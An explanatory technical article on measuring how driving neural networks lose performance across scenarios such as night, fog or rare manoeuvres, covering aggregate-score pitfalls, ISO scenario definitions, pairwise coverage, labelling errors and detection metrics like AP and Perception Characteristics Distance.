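# Measuring how a neural network's performance degrades from one driving scenario to another

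## What the measure is and why an average score is not enough

Scenario-based performance degradation measures how much worse a neural network performs in one driving scenario than in another. An engineer sorts the test data into scenarios, such as driving at night in rain or turning left at a junction without signals, and scores the network separately in each. The engineer then compares each score with the network's score under easy conditions, usually clear daylight, and reports the difference as a loss in performance. A conventional test gives one score for all the data.

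Neural networks learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules, and driving systems use them for several jobs. An object detector takes a camera image and returns a box and a class for each vehicle, pedestrian or sign in it. A path predictor returns the likely positions of a road user, or of the car itself, over the next few seconds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of unusual driving situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the traditional design as modular, with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. An end-to-end network instead maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. The measure applies to all of these networks, but the definition of good performance depends on the job. A sign classifier is scored by accuracy, the share of signs it gets right, while a path predictor is scored by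 average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the predicted path and the recorded one.

### Terms

An operating condition is one describable feature of the surroundings or traffic, with a finite set of values. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives three examples, which are weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and the road ahead (straight or curvy). A scenario fixes a value for each condition, so (sunny, stone, straight) is one scenario and (rainy, tarmac, curvy) is another. These three conditions alone give 18 scenarios. A scenario can also be defined by a manoeuvre or an event. Xu and colleagues use eleven categories, including construction zones, debris on the road and vehicles cutting into the lane. A scenario is always a class of situations, and a single recorded or simulated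 instance of it is a clip or a run. Machine-learning papers outside driving often use the word "slice" for much the same thing.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is designed to operate in. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from the standards body SAE, which lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The paper gives the example of a vehicle developed for highways, for which mountain roads are outside the intended use. The ODD affects how a bad score in a given scenario should be interpreted. A bad score on mountain roads is a reason to keep that vehicle off them, whereas a bad score in highway fog is a defect if fog is within the ODD.

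Performance loss is measured against a baseline condition. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study of stop-sign detection, fully specifies its baseline as no cloud, no precipitation, no fog, a clear sun angle and nothing blocking the sign. The study varies cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles over three levels each and combines them with four types of adversarial condition, which gives 972 scenarios to compare with the baseline.

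Two figures then express the loss:

- absolute drop = baseline score − score in the scenario
- relative drop = absolute drop ÷ baseline score

A classifier that gets 98% of signs right in clear daylight and 60% at night has an absolute drop of 38 percentage points and a relative drop of 38.8%. The aggregate score is a single figure calculated over the test data from all scenarios.

### Where the measure comes from

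The name comes from a 2018 paper by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom worked at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria. They wanted evidence about neural networks that a safety engineer could use. Ordinary software testing can measure how many branches of a program the tests have exercised, but in a neural network the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which may be in the millions. Counting how many neurons a test set activates is feasible, but whether a single neuron activates usually has little to do with whether the output is right. They therefore proposed eight metrics covering four attributes: robustness, interpretability, completeness (whether the training data covers the important scenarios) and correctness.

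The fifth of the eight is the "scenario based performance degradation metric", which the paper describes in one sentence beginning "Here we omit details". An engineer can start from a familiar measure, such as validation accuracy or the mean time between failures, and either analyse each scenario separately or discount the overall value for scenarios missing from the data. The discount factor can come from the paper's scenario coverage metric, which is the share of all pairs of conditions that the data contains. Separate analysis shows where the network does badly within the available data, while the discount lowers confidence in the score to account for missing scenarios.

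The paper gives no formula, baseline condition or worked example for this metric, which is the only one of the eight without a symbol. The preceding entry in the list, on adversarial confidence loss, is more detailed. The engineer distorts each image in several ways, records the largest fall in the network's output and averages these falls over the test set. In the paper's example, one distortion lowers the network's probability that a vehicle is a car from 0.91 to 0.69, a loss of 0.22. This loss is easy to interpret because the same image is used before and after the distortion. Scenario comparisons usually lack this advantage, because the night-time images in a test set show different streets, traffic and pedestrians from the daytime images, and some of the difference in score may come from those.

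Later that year, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) presented *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox built partly on these metrics. They give per-scenario performance a specific place in a safety argument, which they write in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by concrete evidence. The top claim is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software around it have no faults. They divide this claim by phase of work into data preparation, training and validation, testing and generalisation, and operation.

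The paper places per-scenario performance under training and validation, where it refines one of that phase's goals, a sufficient correctness rate. Scenario coverage belongs to data preparation. The paper's example of a violation is a data set recorded only in sunny weather for a vehicle that must also drive in snow. Resistance to known disturbances such as haze belongs to testing. This separation is sensible because a team could collect enough snow footage to satisfy the coverage goal and still end up with a network that performs badly in snow. The correctness rate alone would not necessarily reveal the problem.

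It is less clear how much of this the software ever carried out. fortiss says on its page *Software nn-dependabilit-kit* that the kit "facilitates" considering performance under different operating scenarios. The two worked examples in the toolbox paper cover a formal proof about a network that picks which car an adaptive cruise control should follow, and the effect of image disturbances on a traffic-sign classifier, not performance across scenarios. The *nn-dependability-kit* code repository has example notebooks for scenario coverage, neuron coverage, interpretation, runtime monitoring and "additional metrics", but none whose title refers to per-scenario performance. The 2018 proposal is best read as a sketch that gives the measure a name, a purpose and a position in a safety argument. The procedure for producing a trustworthy figure comes from later work.

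### How a better average can go with a worse network

Suppose 97% of the frames in a test set show ordinary driving and 3% show a rare scenario, such as a pedestrian at night in fog. A team has one network in service and a candidate to replace it.

| | Ordinary frames (97%) | Rare frames (3%) | Aggregate score | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current network | 98% | 60% | 96.86% | 38 points |
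| Candidate | 99% | 40% | 97.23% | 59 points |

The current network's aggregate score is 0.97 × 98 + 0.03 × 60 = 96.86, and the candidate's is 0.97 × 99 + 0.03 × 40 = 97.23. The candidate scores 0.37 points higher, so a team that looked only at this score would adopt it. In 100,000 frames, the candidate makes 970 fewer errors in ordinary driving but 600 more in the rare scenario, where it fails on 60% of frames compared with the current network's 40%.

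The same calculation works for any number of scenarios. Write w for the share of the test data in a scenario and a for the score there, with the shares adding up to one. The aggregate A is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

and a change in the network changes it by

ΔA = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + … + wₙΔaₙ.

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a scenario that makes up a fraction w of the test data can change the average accuracy by at most w. A scenario that makes up 3% of the data can lower the average by 3 points if the network's accuracy in it falls from 100% to 0%. The current network starts at 60% in that scenario, so a drop to 0% would lower the average by only 1.8 points.

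The formula also gives how far the score in a single rare scenario can fall without lowering the aggregate. If that scenario has share w, its score can fall by (1 − w)/w times the gain everywhere else. At a 3% share, that multiplier is about 32.3. The candidate gained one point in ordinary driving, so its accuracy in the rare scenario could have fallen by 32.3 points, to 27.7%, before the aggregate declined.

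Many of the situations that worry safety engineers make up less than three per cent of driving. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for long-tail scenarios, which are individually rare but of many kinds. Their automated search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. If a test set mirrored those logs, a network that went from perfect performance to complete failure in all of these situations would lose only 0.03 points of aggregate accuracy, and a 0.03-point improvement on everything else would cancel the loss. A single category, such as cyclists losing control nearby, would affect the average even less.

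The shares in the formula are shares of the test data, so whoever assembles the test data chooses them, deliberately or not. This scenario mix can decide which network scores higher. In the example above, the two networks tie when rare frames make up about 4.8% of the test set. With more rare frames, the current network scores higher, and on an even split it leads by 79% to 69.5%. An aggregate score therefore depends on both the network and the scenario mix, and two teams that report aggregates from differently composed test sets have not measured the same thing.

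Because ADE is an average over clips, it divides into scenario shares as accuracy does. But it has no upper limit, so a rare scenario can change it considerably. If 97% of clips have an error of 1 metre and 3% have an error of 10 metres, the mean is 1.27 metres. The rare failures raise the mean by more than a quarter, but a network with an error of 1.27 metres on every clip would have the same mean, so the mean alone does not show which clips failed. Mean average precision, the standard score for object detectors, pools detections across frames before ranking them, so it does not divide exactly into scenario shares, although frequent scenarios still supply most of the objects it is calculated from.

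The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who named it hidden stratification. A model can reach a leading overall accuracy while consistently missing a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

### What an average leaves out besides frequency

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list "safety-agnostic performance evaluation" among fourteen safety concerns about perception networks. Their concern is that the usual average metrics, such as false positive and false negative rates, are insufficient for safety-relevant applications, especially when the test set comes mostly from the common part of the distribution, because many easy cases can then hide poor results on difficult ones. In their example, a detection test set has too many large, unobstructed objects, so its mean score is an unreliable guide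 to performance on the road.

They also object that standard evaluation treats every object as equally important, although an object close to the car usually matters more for safety than one far away. A missed pedestrian just in front of the bumper counts the same as a missed van on the horizon. Safety engineers commonly define risk as exposure (how often a situation arises) multiplied by severity (how bad the consequences are). Test data that resembles real driving accounts for exposure automatically, since frequent situations contribute more frames, but the evaluation accounts for severity only if someone adds it.

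In the worked example, the candidate network makes 600 more errors in the rare scenario and 970 fewer ordinary errors. If all errors were equally serious, the aggregate score would correctly favour the candidate. But the candidate carries the greater risk once an error in the rare scenario is more than about 1.6 times as serious as an ordinary one (970 divided by 600). Missing a pedestrian in fog seems far more than 1.6 times as serious as, say, placing a parked car slightly wrongly in daylight.

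In a recent American case, failures of this kind clustered in poor visibility. Jalopnik reported in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that the US road-safety regulator had upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. The inquiry concerns nine incidents, including one that killed a pedestrian, in which the system did not detect in time that sun glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. Nine incidents among more than three million vehicles would hardly affect a fleet-wide average, but grouping them by visibility gives the regulator something specific to investigate.

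Scoring each scenario separately addresses the frequency problem, because each scenario gets its own score however few frames it has. It helps less with severity, because the distant van and the nearby pedestrian in the night scenario still count the same unless the chosen metric distinguishes them. A night-time test set can also contain too many easy, well-lit objects. Abrecht and colleagues therefore call for both metrics that take safety relevance into account and purpose-built test sets and slices that need not mirror how often situations occur in reality.

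Evaluators also can't safely assume in advance which scenarios will turn out badly. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it was absent from development, and that some cases, such as a heavily obscured pedestrian, may be impossible to learn to detect with a single type of sensor. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving networks on individual manoeuvres under image noise and found that the aggregate noise limit was too lenient for some manoeuvres and too strict for others.

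Splitting the data, however, can leave too few frames in some categories to measure performance. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), an audit of pedestrian detection, reports high miss rates for small and partly hidden pedestrians but omits night and glare from its breakdown because the selected frames contained too few or no examples of these conditions. At the 0.03% share that Xu and colleagues found, a random sample of 10,000 frames would contain about three long-tail frames to cover all eleven categories.

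## Dividing operating conditions into scenarios and checking coverage

Engineers divide driving into scenarios mainly by surroundings (weather, light and road) or by the car's behaviour (such as following another car, turning or stopping). *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) mostly uses surroundings. Its labels include five kinds of weather (sunny, rainy, snowy, foggy and cloudy), five road conditions (smooth, rough, wet, icy and construction) and two times of day. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) mostly uses behaviour. It sorts clips by type of motion, speed, direction, acceleration and whether the car is following another, as well as by traffic lights and road curvature. In one dataset of driving videos, these seven categories produce 108 scenarios.

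A score for rain averages over every manoeuvre in the rainy clips. If most of those clips show a car following another along a straight road, a path predictor can score well overall and still fail at left turns in the rain. *When and How Severely* measures an example of this in its manoeuvre tests.

A score for left turns, on the other hand, averages over everything the camera might have recorded during them. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues argue in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) that scenario-based tests mainly vary speeds and distances. For a vision network, this mostly changes where objects appear in the image and how large they are. The network might recognise people in front of buildings but not in front of a park, or from the front but not from the side, and a test built on manoeuvres would not separate these cases. These examples illustrate a conceptual argument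 and are not measured failures. The same problem affects a division by weather, since a good score for pedestrians in rain can hide poor recognition of people who are stooping.

The best way to divide operating conditions depends on the network. Weather and light are natural choices for an object detector, and manoeuvres are natural for a path predictor. An end-to-end network needs both, so the number of scenarios grows very quickly.

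### Definitions in the ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes several standards on this subject under the shared title *Road vehicles*, which are easiest to tell apart by number. ISO 34501 (2022), the vocabulary, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the automated vehicle and its interactions as it drives. A scene is a snapshot of the vehicle, the other road users, the fixed surroundings and the relationships between them. ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, defines a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow one another in time, with goals and values, influenced by actions and events. A note in ISO 34501 states that the two definitions are intended to mean the same thing.

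Both definitions describe a single course of events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car braking and the pedestrian reaching the other side. A performance score has to cover a whole class of such events, which ISO 34504 (2024) calls a "scenario category". An engineer attaches tags such as "daytime" or "heavy rain" to each scenario, and a category contains every scenario that has all of the category's tags. The standard notes that there is no best way to arrange scenarios in a hierarchy, and gives road layout and driving behaviour as two options.

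ISO allows categories to overlap, so a clip of heavy rain in daytime belongs to both "daytime" and "heavy rain". This is convenient for searching a database, but a team that scores the two categories separately counts heavy daytime rain twice. The shares then don't add up to one, as the aggregate score requires. For the scenario scores to add up to the aggregate, each clip needs exactly one value for each condition.

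ISO 34503 (2023) helps with the choice of conditions. It sets requirements for a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of conditions that a developer uses to write down an ODD. ISO's 2022 draft of this standard has three main branches:

- scenery, such as zones, junctions, lanes and road surface
- environmental conditions, such as wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself

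The draft also separates the ODD from the scenario, because a scenario includes how road users behave, either within the ODD or outside it. Developers must compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage.

### Counting pairs instead of scenarios

The obvious measure of coverage is the number of scenarios in the data divided by the number of possible scenarios. Cheng and colleagues show in their toolbox paper why this soon becomes useless. They take five conditions:

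- weather: cloudy, rainy or sunny
- time: day or night
- the vehicle's current lane: inner or outer
- curvature: straight, left bend or right bend
- surface: dry or wet

These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. Six photographs of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich, each from a different scenario, cover 6 of the 72, or 8.3%. According to the paper, the number of conditions can easily reach 40 in practice. Even if each has only two values, there are 2⁴⁰ scenarios, or about 1.1 trillion, and one ten-second clip of each would add up to roughly 348,000 years of video.

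Their alternative comes from combinatorial testing, a method for testing software and hardware. The data has to contain every pair of values from two different conditions, but not every full combination. They call this 2-projection coverage, and it is also known as pairwise coverage. Every image needs a label for every condition before the calculation can start. The steps are then:

1. For each pair of conditions, draw a table with the values of one as rows and the values of the other as columns.
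2. For each image, mark the cell in each table that matches its labels.
3. Divide the number of marked cells by the total number of cells.

An example in the earlier metrics paper by Cheng and colleagues has 18 scenarios, made by combining three weather conditions, three road surfaces and two road shapes. The table for weather and surface has 9 cells, and the tables for weather and shape and for surface and shape have 6 each. The two images in the data, (sunny, stone, straight) and (rainy, tarmac, curvy), each mark a different cell in every table, so coverage is (2 + 2 + 2) / (9 + 6 + 6) = 6/21, or 29%.

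The paper misprints this denominator once as 2 + 6 + 6 and later gives it correctly as 9 + 6 + 6. The misprint would put coverage at 6/14, or 43%. Coverage actually reaches 43% only after a third image, (cloudy, mud, curvy), raises it to 9/21.

With the five motorway conditions there are ten tables, which have these numbers of cells:

| | Time (2) | Lane (2) | Curvature (3) | Surface (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
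| Weather (3) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Time (2) | | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lane (2) | | | 6 | 4 |
| Curvature (3) | | | | 6 |

The toolbox reports that the six photographs cover 32 of the 57 cells, or 56%. Each photograph marks one cell in each of the ten tables, for 60 marks in total, but 28 of them fall on cells that another photograph has already marked.

The software also suggests what to record next. For these photographs it proposes (cloudy, night, inner lane, right bend, dry), which would fill seven new cells, the most any single image could, and raise coverage to 39/57, or 68%. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) formulates this choice as an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. The solver sets exactly one value of each condition to 1, counts an empty cell as filled only if both of its values equal 1, and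 maximises the number of newly filled cells.

Some pairs cannot occur, and an engineer can exclude them with constraints. The toolbox paper gives the example

0 ≤ sunny + night ≤ 1,

which stops the solver from proposing an image that is both sunny and taken at night. Under the definition that Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka use, an impossible pair also drops out of the denominator, so 57 would become 56.

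The only weather values are cloudy, rainy and sunny, so the engineer's constraint ruling out sunny nights leaves clear nights without a scenario. Clear nights are common, and an evaluator would want clips of them to measure the effect of darkness without rain or cloud. Renaming "sunny" as "clear" would remove the need for the constraint.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also tried the method on a detector for vehicles ahead. They used six conditions, including the number of lanes and the presence of oncoming traffic. The 15 tables, one for each pair of conditions, have 70 cells in total. One cell is impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. They started with five captured images, and their software proposed six more, which they generated with a driving simulator. Together, the 11 images covered the other 69 cells. Covering every possible scenario would have taken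 72 images.

### What full pairwise coverage can miss

A data set can contain every pair of values and still lack a dangerous combination of three. Suppose there are three conditions with two values each, and the data consists of four clips:

| Clip | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Rain | Straight |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Bend |
| 3 | Day | Rain | Bend |
| 4 | Day | Dry | Straight |

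The clips fill all four cells in each of the three tables, so pairwise coverage is 100%. However, they include only four of the eight scenarios, and none shows a bend at night in rain.

*WM-Cov* (2026), which measures the adequacy of simulated driving tests, combines coverage of single values with coverage of pairs. It does so because driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour rather than from one category alone. This is a good reason to check pairs as well as single values, but it doesn't justify stopping there. Rain reduces grip, darkness shortens the view and a bend hides the road ahead, so a network could plausibly handle any two of these and fail with all three.

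An engineer can check triples of conditions instead of pairs, but there are many more combinations to cover. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka consider 20 conditions with three values each, which make about 3.5 billion scenarios. Checking pairs requires only 190 tables of 9 cells, or 1,710 cells. The paper gives 10,260 cells for triples, but the correct figure is 30,780, because there are 1,140 sets of three conditions with 27 combinations each. They acknowledge that full coverage may not be feasible for larger groups of conditions. A sensible compromise is to check all pairs and add by hand the triples that an engineer has reason to worry about. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a criticism from earlier work that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine what level of coverage is meaningful.

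Coverage also measures only which pairs of conditions appear in the data, not how well the network performs on them. One photograph of a wet road at night fills the cell for that pair, but as test data it can only give an accuracy of 0% or 100%. The six motorway photographs fill more than half of the cells, although they all show the same place. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka partly deal with this by giving each value a weight, and the weights determine how many images a cell needs to count as full. If every value has a weight of 2 and the weights multiply, each pair needs four images, but the network could still get all four wrong.

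The calculation also can't detect conditions missing from the list, so a data set without fog can score 100% if nobody listed fog. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures from de Gelder and colleagues that help separate gaps in the data from gaps in the list. One measures how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover. The other measures how much of the driving data the scenario categories cover. A low value on the second means that many clips, such as those from clear nights in the motorway example, fit no category. Neither measure can find a group of failures within an existing category, because that requires an automatic search of the data.

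### How finely to divide

The score for a coarse scenario is an average, so it can hide a failure just as the aggregate score can. Suppose 500 night clips include 450 on lit streets, where a network gets 95% right, and 50 on unlit roads, where it gets 50% right. The night score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%, which looks acceptable. Splitting night into lit and unlit roads reveals the failure, but the score for unlit roads is based on only 50 clips.

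Adding a condition with two values halves the average number of clips per scenario. A team with 10,000 clips and 72 scenarios has an average of about 139 clips per scenario. Adding three such conditions makes 576 scenarios with an average of about 17 clips each, and many would have none because real driving data is uneven. The clips in a narrower scenario are more alike, so its score has a clearer meaning, but the score is less certain because it is based on fewer clips.

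ISO 34504 arranges tags in trees. "Pedestrian" is at the top level, and below it are child, adult, person in a wheelchair and others. An engineer can label clips at the finest level the labellers can manage, then report scores at whichever level has enough data. Fine tags are easy to merge later, and starting with them avoids having to relabel clips to separate children from adults.

It makes sense to divide scenarios more finely where a hidden failure would do the most harm. A pedestrian detector should probably be scored separately on lit and unlit roads, but probably not in light and moderate wind. ISO 34505, a companion standard in ISO's *Road vehicles* series, covers the evaluation of scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity.

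### Where the labels come from

Everything above assumes that each clip is labelled correctly, but some tags are ambiguous, and two teams can use them to sort the same clips differently. ISO 34504 gives the example of a bus with six cars around it. One car is clearly in front of the bus and another clearly is not, but the label for the other four depends on whether the labeller compares front bumpers, rear bumpers or centres. Similarly, a team may tag a vehicle as "faster" whenever it exceeds the test vehicle's speed, or only when it does so by more than 1 m/s for at least a second.

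People can label clips by hand, but this is slow. For *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025), annotators labelled 257 of about 800 scenes recorded in Germany. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, and the annotators worked from its middle frame. One frame is enough to label the weather, which seldom changes in 20 seconds, but it may not show a short tunnel that the car enters and leaves during the scene.

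Metadata takes less work to use. A clip's time and position show whether the sun was up, and the vehicle's motion data shows whether it braked or turned. Existing text descriptions are another source, and *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* uses a program to translate their phrases into fixed categories. These methods depend on what someone recorded, and *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) observes that existing datasets do not give equal access to every element of an ODD.

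Many recent projects label driving clips with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. *M4World* (2026) gives such a model only the first frame of each clip and asks for the weather and time of day, although some of its sequences last about a minute. The project uses these labels to train a simulator, where an occasional error may do little harm. In a performance test, labeling only the first frame would cause a clip that starts in daylight and ends in a tunnel to be counted entirely as daylight.

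The prompt can also merge conditions that an evaluator wants to keep apart. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) prompts the model to label a scene "rainy" if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflective, there are puddles, or the wipers are on. A wet road in sunshine after a shower therefore counts as rainy. Falling rain obscures the camera's view, while a wet road mainly adds reflections and reduces grip, so either could cause a drop in performance on "rainy" scenes. Data labelled this way also could never fill the pairwise cell for a sunny day and a wet road.

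Such models are probably less reliable for finely defined scenarios than for broad ones. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tests them on 232 concepts, including 12 weather conditions, 55 road markings and 96 scenery elements. It describes steady progress on broad context such as weather and lighting, but cites findings from neighbouring fields, including augmented reality, that these models have difficulty with precise states and fine-grained attributes.

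### What labelling errors do to the loss

Labelling errors usually make scenarios look more alike than they are. Take the earlier sign classifier, with its 98% in daylight and 60% at night. Suppose 10% of the clips labelled "night" are really from daytime, and 5% of those labelled "day" are really from night. The measured night score is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 98 = 63.8%, the measured day score is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%, and the drop shrinks from 38 points to 32.3. In general,

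measured drop = (1 − e − d) × true drop,

where e is the share of wrong clips in the scenario and d is the share of clips in the baseline that belong to the scenario. The formula assumes that mislabelled clips are typical of the condition they really come from.

Labelling errors distort the score much more when a scenario is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips show the rare scenario, and a labeller is right 95% of the time for both rare and ordinary clips. It finds 95 of the rare clips but also gives the rare label to 5% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, which is 495 clips. Only 95 of the 590 clips with the rare label, or 16%, belong there. If the true scores are again 98% for ordinary clips and 60% for rare ones, the network appears to get about 92% right in the rare scenario, and the measured drop is about 6 points instead of 38. Checking the 590 clips with the rare label by hand would reveal the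 problem, with far less work than checking all 10,000.

Labeling errors can also exaggerate a loss. If a model labels only the darkest images as night, the night scenario contains the hardest clips, and the tested network's score on it is too low.

In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the robotaxi developer Nuro measured how well automatic labelling works on a large scale. They used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. Their 68 labels are types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, and do not include weather or light. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from the numerical representation that the vehicle's perception software has already computed, rather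 than from raw images.

On 2,000 further scenes, the vision-language model averaged an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT averaged 0.80. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Labelling all 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours by hand and about 183 hours with SCOUT.

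SCOUT did worst on conflicts with a turning vehicle, where its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.72. If a team used SCOUT's labels to score a driving network, about 21% of the scenes labeled as turning conflicts would be mislabeled. By the formula above, the measured drop in performance would be at most 79% of the true drop.

The F1 scores call for caution because the test labels may contain errors. Yildiz and colleagues describe the labels in one place as the manual work of experts and in another as the output of a mostly automated annotator that they treat as human. The scores therefore measure agreement with a largely automatic procedure. Two other figures for the vision-language model are hard to reconcile. It matched all 68 labels in 76.2% of scenes but agreed on only 84.5% of individual labels. If both figures cover all 68 labels, the remaining 23.8% of scenes must average about 44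 wrong labels each. That seems implausible for a model with an F1 score of 0.84, so Yildiz and colleagues may have calculated the two rates on different bases.

Using SCOUT's labels to evaluate the vehicle that supplied its input carries a further risk. If the perception software barely registers a motorcycle crossing in front of the car, its internal representation may contain too little for SCOUT to recognise the conflict. SCOUT would then leave the scene out of the crossing scenario because perception failed, and the score for that scenario would rise. Yildiz and colleagues did not test for this. An evaluator could avoid this risk by labelling at least a sample of scenes using a source that the vehicle's perception does not influence, such as human review of the video.

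## Choosing what counts as performance in each scenario

The measured drop in performance in a scenario depends on the score used. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026), in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, trained a network to locate the lane centre in images from a small wheeled robot, then tested it on images with fog, rain and other faults added by a generative model. On clear images the mean squared error was about 0.011, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.105. In the worst fog the root-mean-square error was 0.209, a rise of 99%. R², the share of the variation in lane position that the network accounts for, fell only from about 0.85 to 0.755, a relative drop of 11%.

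These two figures are hard to reconcile. If lane positions varied equally in both sets, doubling the root-mean-square error would quadruple the squared error and lower R² to about 0.4. Either the positions vary more in the fog images or Pasandideh and Rettberg calculated the errors in different ways. R² depends on how much the correct answers vary, so a network can get a higher R² on a winding road than on a straight one with the same error.

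Scores can cover anything from a single component, such as an object detector, to the whole drive. Scores for the whole drive are more closely related to actual harm, but component scores are easier to obtain and help show which component failed.

### Precision, recall and mAP

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The detector assigns a confidence to each box, and the evaluator counts only boxes above a chosen threshold, so both precision and recall depend on that threshold.

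Suppose a test set contains five pedestrians, at 8, 15, 30, 45 and 60 metres. A detector returns these boxes in daylight and in low sun:

| Rank | Confidence | Daylight | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Pedestrian at 8 m | Pedestrian at 15 m |
| 2 | 0.90 | Pedestrian at 15 m | Pedestrian at 30 m |
| 3 | 0.80 | False detection | False detection |
| 4 | 0.70 | Pedestrian at 30 m | Pedestrian at 45 m |
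| 5 | 0.40 | Pedestrian at 45 m | Pedestrian at 60 m |
| Missed | | Pedestrian at 60 m | Pedestrian at 8 m |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, three of the four boxes are correct, so precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 admits the fifth box and raises both to 80%. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a threshold. The evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each correct box, adds these values up and divides by the number of real pedestrians:

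AP = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/5) ÷ 5 = 0.71

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and often over several IoU thresholds. Some benchmarks smooth the precision values, which changes the result slightly.

AP is 0.71 in both daylight and low sun, so the measured drop is zero. But the detector misses someone 60 metres away in daylight and someone 8 metres away in low sun. AP doesn't reflect this difference because it treats near and distant people alike, a problem Abrecht and colleagues describe. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that AP doesn't account for an object's type or speed, although a pedestrian crossing in front of the car matters far more than a vehicle behind it driving the other way.

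One remedy is to count only the objects that matter. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) limits AP to unoccluded objects that significantly affect the car's planned motion. This removes the distant van from the score, but it could also remove a child half hidden by a parked car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that a standard test subset, called "reasonable", can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle. It proposes building subsets around people close to the car instead.

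An earlier remedy is the weighted confusion table that Cheng and colleagues included among their 2018 metrics. It penalizes each kind of mistake with plus signs: four for mistaking a pedestrian for background, three for mistaking a vehicle for background, two for mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle, and one for any other mistake. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors by day and 20 by night. By day, it mistakes a pedestrian for background 5 times and background for a pedestrian 15 times, and by night the numbers are reversed. Accuracy stays the same, but if each plus sign counts as one point, the penalty rises from 35 to 65.

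The table has no numerical weights, so the size of the loss depends on the weights the user chooses. With weights of 100 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, the penalty would almost triple. The table also gives a pedestrian at 8 metres the same importance as one at 80 metres.

### Perception Characteristics Distance

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure how far away a detector can still find an object reliably. For each image they multiply the IoU of the box by the detector's confidence, so a high score requires both a well-placed box and a confident detection. Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is then

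PCD = max { x : P(y > q) > p },

where x is the distance to the object, y is the product of IoU and confidence, q is the quality the evaluator requires and p is the required probability of exceeding it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the scores against distance, which gives a mean score at each distance.
2. Test for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes significantly, and divide the range there.
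3. Calculate the standard deviation within each segment.
4. Treat the scores at each distance as normally distributed, and calculate the probability that they exceed q.
5. Take the greatest distance at which this probability is above p.

Suppose two detectors both have a mean score of 0.6 at 40 metres, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. If q is 0.5, their scores have an 84% and a 63% chance of exceeding q, respectively. An evaluator who sets p at 70% would accept only the first detector at this distance.

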